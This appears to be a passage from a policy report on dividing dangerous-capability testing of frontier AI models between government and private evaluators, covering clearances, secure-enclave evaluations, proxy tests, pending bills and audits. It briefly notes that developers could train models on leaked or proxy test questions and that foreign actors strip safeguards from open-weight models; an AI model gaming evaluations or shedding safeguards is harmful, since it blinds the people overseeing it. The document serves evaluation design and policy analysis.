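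The table applies these rules to seven tasks. "Cleared" means that the firm has a facility clearance and the staff involved have personal clearances and a need-to-know. For nuclear work, the staff must also be allowed to see Restricted Data.

| Task | Uncleared firm | Cleared firm | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | Can build scenarios from public cases | Can draft scenarios from intelligence | Decides which threats the government will prepare for |
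| Writing questions | Can write most biology, chemistry and cyber questions, but only the open part of a nuclear test | Can write all of them | Decides what new information to classify |
| Building software | Can build nearly all of it | Can install and adapt it on a secret system | Approves the system |
| Running the test | Can run open tests | Can run secret tests | Authorises access |
| Scoring | Can score against published answers or by running an attack | Can score against a secret key | Checks the work and accepts or rejects it |
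| Setting the threshold | Can propose one from public evidence | Can propose one from secret evidence | Must adopt it |
| Deciding on release | Can advise the developer | Can advise the developer or the government | Can intervene only under a separate legal power |

Building the test software is the easiest task to hand over, because a program that sends questions to a model and records the replies need not contain secrets. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for doing this. An agency can copy such a program onto a classified computer and load its own questions there.

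The last row is unusual because a private party, the developer, already makes the main decision, which is whether to release the model. Officials who want to stop a release need a separate power, such as export controls, and they can't delegate that power to a testing firm.

Some testing companies would leave more to the government than the law requires. Scale AI, which wrote the DualChem chemistry benchmark, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" as well as the policy decisions. Under the 1998 statute, a contractor could also do much of the analysis, as long as officials were free to reject it.

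### Schemes that already delegate testing

Governments have used private testers for computer security for decades. The nearest American precedent is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), an NSA-run programme that approves commercial products such as firewalls for use in national-security systems. The manufacturer hires a private laboratory that NIST's accreditation programme has vetted. The laboratory tests the product against published requirements, and NIAP then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to certify the product.

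The government has a similar scheme for cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). In its traditional form, a cloud company pays an accredited assessor to examine its security, and a federal agency uses the assessor's report to decide whether to use the service.

Both schemes save the government a lot of work, but the company under test chooses and pays the tester. A tester that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Accreditation and official review reduce this pressure but don't remove it. The pressure could be worse in AI, which has so few leading developers that losing one as a customer could ruin a small evaluator.

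The schemes also rely on public requirements. A firewall maker can read the requirements and build a better firewall, which is what the NSA wants. An AI developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them, so accredited AI testing laboratories would have to keep the questions from their own customers. If the questions were classified, every laboratory would need cleared staff and an approved system, and each extra laboratory would be another place where the questions could leak.

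Britain's CHECK scheme shows that private testers can work under such conditions. The National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government and other important networks by trying to break into them. The testers need security clearances and professional qualifications. The organisation that owns the network hires them, so nobody pays for a test of their own product. But CHECK companies look for weaknesses in one customer's network and don't decide whether a product is too dangerous for everyone else.

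The European Union has gone furthest in hiring private groups to assess AI models for weapons risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has given a consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit, a three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says the group will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio (2026) confirmed the award and the organisations involved. SecureBio will supply its virology test, write new biological tests and measure how well human experts do on them.

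The contractors' role begins well before testing. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they run workshops with the AI Office to produce risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds. In the American table, these are the tasks closest to government policy. In the EU, private experts help draft the scenarios and thresholds, while the AI Office keeps the power to act against a developer.

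The Commission pays for the work, which avoids the main weakness of NIAP and FedRAMP. The new tests will be private to the Commission, so developers can't train on them. The two announcements don't mention clearances or secret weapons data. The consortium can do a lot in biology and chemistry without either, but for nuclear weapons it will face the answer-key problem unless a nuclear-armed European country lends it people who know the answers. France is the only EU member state with nuclear weapons.

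### FFRDCs as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to choose the outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark from its own federally funded research and development centers. It suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

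The main attraction of these centres is that they don't depend on AI companies for funding. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the Federation concludes that they have "no stake" in whether a model is a covered frontier model. The regulations support much of this conclusion. Gallo explains that FFRDCs must be objective, free from organisational conflicts of interest and open with their sponsor about what they do. They may not use their special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

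However, that ban on competing covers only the centre, not the organisation that runs it. Carnegie Mellon and MIT can seek research money from AI developers for their other departments. A university president might not welcome a finding that embarrassed a large donor, even if none of the donor's money went to the centre. The centres could deal with this by publishing their parent organisations' funding from developers and excluding staff with personal ties to those developers.

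Dependence on the government is a larger problem. MITRE runs six of the country's 41 FFRDCs, and they spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in the 2024 financial year. The NSA is the main sponsor of the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre sponsored by the NSA would find it awkward to report that the agency had set a bad threshold or marked a model wrongly. The Federation counts the centres' "existing working relationships" with the agencies as an advantage. These relationships do help, because the centres know the subject and have secure buildings, but working for an agency every day also makes an assessor less independent of it.

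The risk is smaller when the assessor checks technical details. An engineer who finds that ten hacking tasks don't work can show it, and the NSA would benefit from knowing. She would be under more pressure if she thought the agency had set the threshold low to see more models. A centre with a different sponsor would be better for that kind of review. For example, the Energy Department's laboratories could check the NSA's test. A biological test could go to the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which the Department of Homeland Security sponsors and Battelle runs.

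The Federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money but says this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. However, the centres may not have staff to spare, because Congress limits how many staff-years the Defense Department's FFRDCs may work for the department each year. In 2018, officials told GAO that demand was well above the limit and that some work had to wait. A 30-day review can't be postponed to the next year. The limit doesn't apply to work for other agencies, so CAISI could commission the assessments instead, if the department agreed.

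Another possibility is a new centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and could compete with industry for staff. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs, but the ban doesn't cover Commerce. A new laboratory would depend less on the NSA, but it would need years to build up the cleared staff that the existing centres have.

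### Testing without revealing the secrets

Clearances would matter less if a test could run without either side seeing the other's secrets, and CAISI is working with OpenMined to make that possible. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons the data, the model or the benchmark may have to stay confidential.

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A test might run like this:

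1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the exact program that will run the test.
2. The computer starts the program in the enclave, and the chip produces a signed statement showing which program is running.
3. Each side checks the statement. The developer then sends the key that unlocks the model's weights, and the evaluator sends the key that unlocks the questions.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
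5. The program releases only the results that both sides agreed to in advance.

OpenMined first tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in a small pilot, described in its paper *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used a set of biology questions and an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. It showed that the software worked, but Anthropic didn't have to trust the software with valuable weights.

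Google went further in August 2026 with a test of one of its proprietary Gemini Flash Lite models, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. The questions came from unpublished sets belonging to Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This is good evidence that the method can work with a commercial model, though Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and nothing in the test was classified.

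The method would help a government test a model without receiving a copy of its weights. It would help an uncleared evaluator less, because writing classified questions requires knowing classified information, and reading the model's answers may reveal more. An uncleared firm could at most operate the machine and see the final score.

Even a score can reveal a secret answer key. If the questions are public and a firm can submit its own answers, it could change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. With 200 true-or-false questions, about 200 attempts would give it the whole key. The government could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and releasing only a broad result, such as "low" or "high".

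Officials would also have to approve the enclave for holding secrets. In Google's pilot, the company that owned the model also supplied the cloud. Encryption is supposed to make that safe, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have extracted secrets from enclaves. A government might accept that risk for unpublished biology questions but not for the design of a nuclear weapon. It could also put the enclave on its own classified computer, where the enclave would protect the developer's weights from officials. The developer would still have to send the weights there, and government staff or cleared contractors would run the computer.

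This method works poorly for red-teaming. An expert has to read each reply before choosing the next question, so the enclave must release the replies to her, and she needs a clearance if the subject is secret.

### Calibrating an open test against a secret one

A private firm can write an unclassified proxy test, and the government can compare its results with those of the classified test on the same models. If the two usually agree, the firm can test new models without access to secrets, and the government can save its experts for the difficult cases. The government would have to tell the firm only how often the tests agreed.

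Suppose the government has run its secret test on 20 models and found that 6 exceed the danger threshold. A private firm that doesn't know the results runs its proxy test on the same 20 models.

| | Over the line in the secret test | Under the line in the secret test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags the model | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Proxy clears the model | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

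The proxy catches 5 of the 6 dangerous models, a detection rate of 83%. If the firm had flagged 8 of the 20 models at random, it would have caught at least 5 of the 6 less than 2% of the time, so the proxy is probably measuring something related to the danger.

But six dangerous models are too few to show how reliable the proxy is. Catching 5 out of 6 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 99.6% for the detection rate, so the proxy might catch almost every dangerous model or miss nearly two in three. The lower limit, L, is the rate at which a proxy would catch 5 or more out of 6 only 2.5% of the time, so 6L⁵(1 − L) + L⁶ = 0.025. The upper limit, U, is the rate at which it would catch 5 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − U⁶ = 0.025.

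The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The proxy wrongly flagged 3 of the 14 safer models, or 21%, and the interval runs from about 5% to 51%. Even if the proxy had caught all 6 dangerous models, its true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

Testing more models would narrow the interval. If the proxy caught 50 of 60 dangerous models, the rate would still be 83%, but the interval would be about 71% to 92%. If the proportion of dangerous models stayed the same, the government would need to put 200 models through the secret test to find 60 dangerous ones. UK AISI tested just over 30 models in its first two years. The models are also not independent, since several may be successive versions from the same company, so 20 models may provide only as much information as ten unrelated ones.

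An agency could learn more from the same models by comparing their scores on the two tests instead of only noting which models crossed the line. Checking whether the proxy and secret tests rank the models in the same order would give officials information from every model, including the 14 under the line. They could also compare the tests topic by topic to find out which parts of the proxy track the secret questions and which only measure general knowledge.

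How good the proxy has to be depends on its use. If it replaced the secret test, one dangerous model in the example would go on sale with a clean result. If it were only a first screen, the firm could lower the score at which the proxy flags a model until it flagged all 6 dangerous models and 7 of the others. The government would then run its secret test on 13 models instead of 20. The extra false alarms would take up some experts' time, but missing a dangerous model would be much worse.

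The proxy and the secret test may not keep agreeing. Developers could train their models on questions like those in the proxy, which would raise the proxy score without making the models more dangerous. A new kind of model might also be good at the secret tasks for reasons the proxy doesn't measure. The agency would have to keep running the secret test on some new models, including a few the proxy had cleared, to find out what the proxy was missing.

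## What would fix or move the line between state and private testing

Who tests AI models depends on law and policy as well as on what is technically possible. Even a proxy test whose results always matched those of a secret test would change little unless officials chose to rely on it. The claim that the state must permanently keep part of the testing can mean that the nature of the secrets requires it, that a statute requires it, or only that current policy does.

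The need for secrecy settles fairly little about which tests the state must run itself. A government that wants to keep a weapon design secret has to decide who learns it and can't leave that choice to a testing firm. But it can give the firm's staff security clearances and let them grade a model's answers. It can also declassify a fact, and then anyone may test whether a model knows it.

Congress can amend the statutes, though that is harder than changing policy. The Atomic Energy Act restricts who may see nuclear weapons information, and the 1998 act on inherently governmental work reserves certain decisions for officials. Both laws long predate frontier models. They limit who can do what in a test but don't require anyone to run one.

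### Arrangements that a president can cancel

The tests depend mostly on policy. The NSA's cyber benchmark exists because of an executive order, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, the lawyer Forrest (2026) describes a mixture of executive orders, a presidential memorandum and export-control directives, with no overarching federal regulations.

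Presidents can undo such decisions quickly. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which rescinded the Biden memorandum that had called for AI safety tests in classified settings, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The Energy Department may continue testing, but no longer under Biden's instruction.

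Memorandum 11 is mainly about using AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced systems. Agencies must also make sure that the systems they use are robust and controllable, which will require testing. But testing whether a model works reliably on a mission is different from testing whether it would help a terrorist.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the Secretary of Energy, among others. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum gives tasks with deadlines to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA, and the government's budget and personnel offices. The Secretary of Energy isn't on that list.

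Crowell & Moring's summary lists two more assignments that could affect testing. The budget office and a committee on national security systems must write rules for AI in those systems. The defence secretary and the intelligence director must arrange, as far as the law permits, for agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A company that quarrels with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did, could lose the contracts that make its models easily available for classified testing.

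The next policy change could come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Because that subject is so broad, the report may include little about testing.

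Policy can also last a long time without a law behind it. De Mooy warns that a review based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. She suggests companies might advertise that their models had completed the review. Customers might then expect it, and a company would find it hard to withdraw even though the review was still voluntary.

### Bills before Congress

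Congress does not appear to have established CAISI in law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would do so. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current allocation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together.

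The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses.

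The bills disagree about who should do the testing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would put it inside the NSA. Developers would have to give the agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the reviews would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

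The deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could get through review because the government had too few experts with security clearances. The NSA would probably have to borrow specialists in chemistry and biology from elsewhere.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. That is largely true today, but the government decides which firms to sponsor for clearances, and it could pay for more capacity. His argument is therefore a stronger case for government testing over the next few years than for a permanent government monopoly.

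The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 but which has not become law, would create a programme at the Energy Department that includes classified testing. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to take part before releasing them, and the department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Because the department already has the weapons laboratories, it could begin testing models for nuclear risks much sooner than a new agency could.

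The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, relies on private testers. It contains the safety provisions of Obernolte and Trahan's draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it went to two House committees on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. The largest would also need continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. They would judge whether the plan itself was good enough. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter Amuse on X, says the Commerce Department would license these organisations, and the Government Accountability Office would check every year whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent.

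Under this bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Private organisations would carry out the assessments, but a government official would still make that decision, much as the 1998 act requires. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill that month and might go ahead without Obernolte.

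Supporters of any of these bills could also try to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The 2026 act tells the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, but only those the military itself uses. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the 2027 act would include three measures on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, though negotiators had not yet released the final text. A separate Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

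### What an uncleared auditor can certify

Some members of Congress want more government testing, while the White House and several states have turned to outside auditors. In the accord of 29 September, six companies agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board oversight committee. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Illinois has gone further with S.B. 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

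| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests or audits | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | NSA, with other agencies | No |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November 2026 | NSA | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Energy Department | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | Private auditors and licensed private organisations | Yes, for large developers |
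| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Auditor hired by the company | No |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Passed | Independent auditor | Yes |

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly. Crowell & Moring lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas the controls should cover. The firm mentions neither nuclear weapons nor clearances in its summary of the one-page text, so the accord probably doesn't specify how an auditor should handle secret material.

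An auditor without a clearance can do useful work on nuclear risk. If she examines a filter like the one Anthropic built from NNSA's list of indicators, she can check that it runs on as many conversations as the company claims and that staff respond to its alerts. She can also give it thousands of harmless questions and count the false alarms. But she can't tell whether NNSA chose the right indicators or whether the model's answers about weapons are correct, though she could check much more in biology and chemistry.

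An AI auditor could honestly certify that the controls work as described, but not that the nuclear risk is low. When financial auditors can't examine an important part of a company's accounts, they say so in a qualified opinion. An AI auditor could do the same and attach a short statement from NNSA that the agency had tested the model. Without the qualification, readers may think that somebody has checked the weapons risk when nobody has.

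Illinois can't solve the problem by demanding a stricter audit, because a state can't sponsor its auditors for federal clearances. A licence under the FRONTIER Act would not count as a clearance either. The companies in the accord gave themselves only four weeks to hire an auditor, far too little time for an uncleared firm to get clearances. They could choose auditors who already have clearances, but an agency would still have to agree that those auditors had a need to know.

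### Discoveries that enlarge the secret part

New laws could change who does the testing, but the models are changing how much of it has to be secret. The cryptographic weaknesses that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 are the clearest recent example. AI companies handled two discoveries very differently at about the same time.

Anthropic used a model to find a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that protects sensitive data online. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them for others to examine. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

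A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the agencies' warning concerned a different discovery, but did not reveal which companies had made it, according to the Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had received a briefing but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

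The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit it to a small team that works closely with the agency, according to unnamed sources in a New York Times report. *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times* (2026), on the Swedish site Techkoll, relays that report, and *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, gives a similar account from the Financial Times and other outlets. Both accounts are second-hand, but such a request would resemble the one that led *Scientific American* to cut Hans Bethe's article in 1950.

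Government involvement could also change the legal status of the work. A company that discovers a new attack on a cipher alone can usually publish it. If its researchers work with the NSA under contract or use the agency's information, officials may be able to classify what they find.

Models can also find flaws in the state's own systems, as Mythos did in the exercise that Senator Warner described on 11 June 2026, and the state has to keep those flaws secret until they are repaired.

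The strongest argument that the state's share of testing will grow is that models are starting to go beyond published science. Evaluators can check a model's answer against the literature only if the answer has been published. As models discover more, a growing share of their dangerous answers will be ones that only a secret programme has reached before, or that nobody has.

But secret findings don't always need government testers, as the companies' cryptographic discoveries show. A mathematician who is shown an attack on a cipher can check it without knowing any state secrets. Such discoveries increase the need for people who can keep a secret, but those people could work for a cleared private firm.

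### Public tests and downloadable models

Other developments make the secret part of testing smaller. In August 2025 Anthropic announced the filter it had built from NNSA's indicators, which gave people without clearances some of the weapons experts' knowledge. In October 2026 Scale AI and CAISI published the DualChem benchmark, and a government has less reason to write a secret chemistry test if it can get a good one written openly.

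Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may matter more than either. Outside testers can examine a closed model only on the developer's terms, but they can keep a copy of an open-weight model, remove its safeguards, retrain it and study its inner workings. Other scientists can repeat their tests on the same weights. UK AISI reported research of this kind on open-weight protein models on 26 October 2026. Private testers could do similar work without an agreement with the developer.

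These models also make secrecy less useful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that Chinese companies were copying American models cheaply and removing the safeguards, which could turn the models into cyber, biological or chemical weapons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* also quotes his estimate that the American lead is six to 12 months. If he is right, a secret test of a leading American model might give the government less than a year's warning before a foreign model could do the same things. The strongest argument for moving the work into the open is that once anyone can download such a model, hospitals, laboratories and software makers need to know quickly what it can do, and a classified report won't reach most of them.

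Downloadable weights help private testers much less with nuclear weapons. A tester can ask the model any question about weapons, but she doesn't have the classified information needed to check its answers. If Zhang and Henderson are right that model weights can be Restricted Data, anyone who shared a copy of a model that had worked out a real nuclear secret could be in legal danger.
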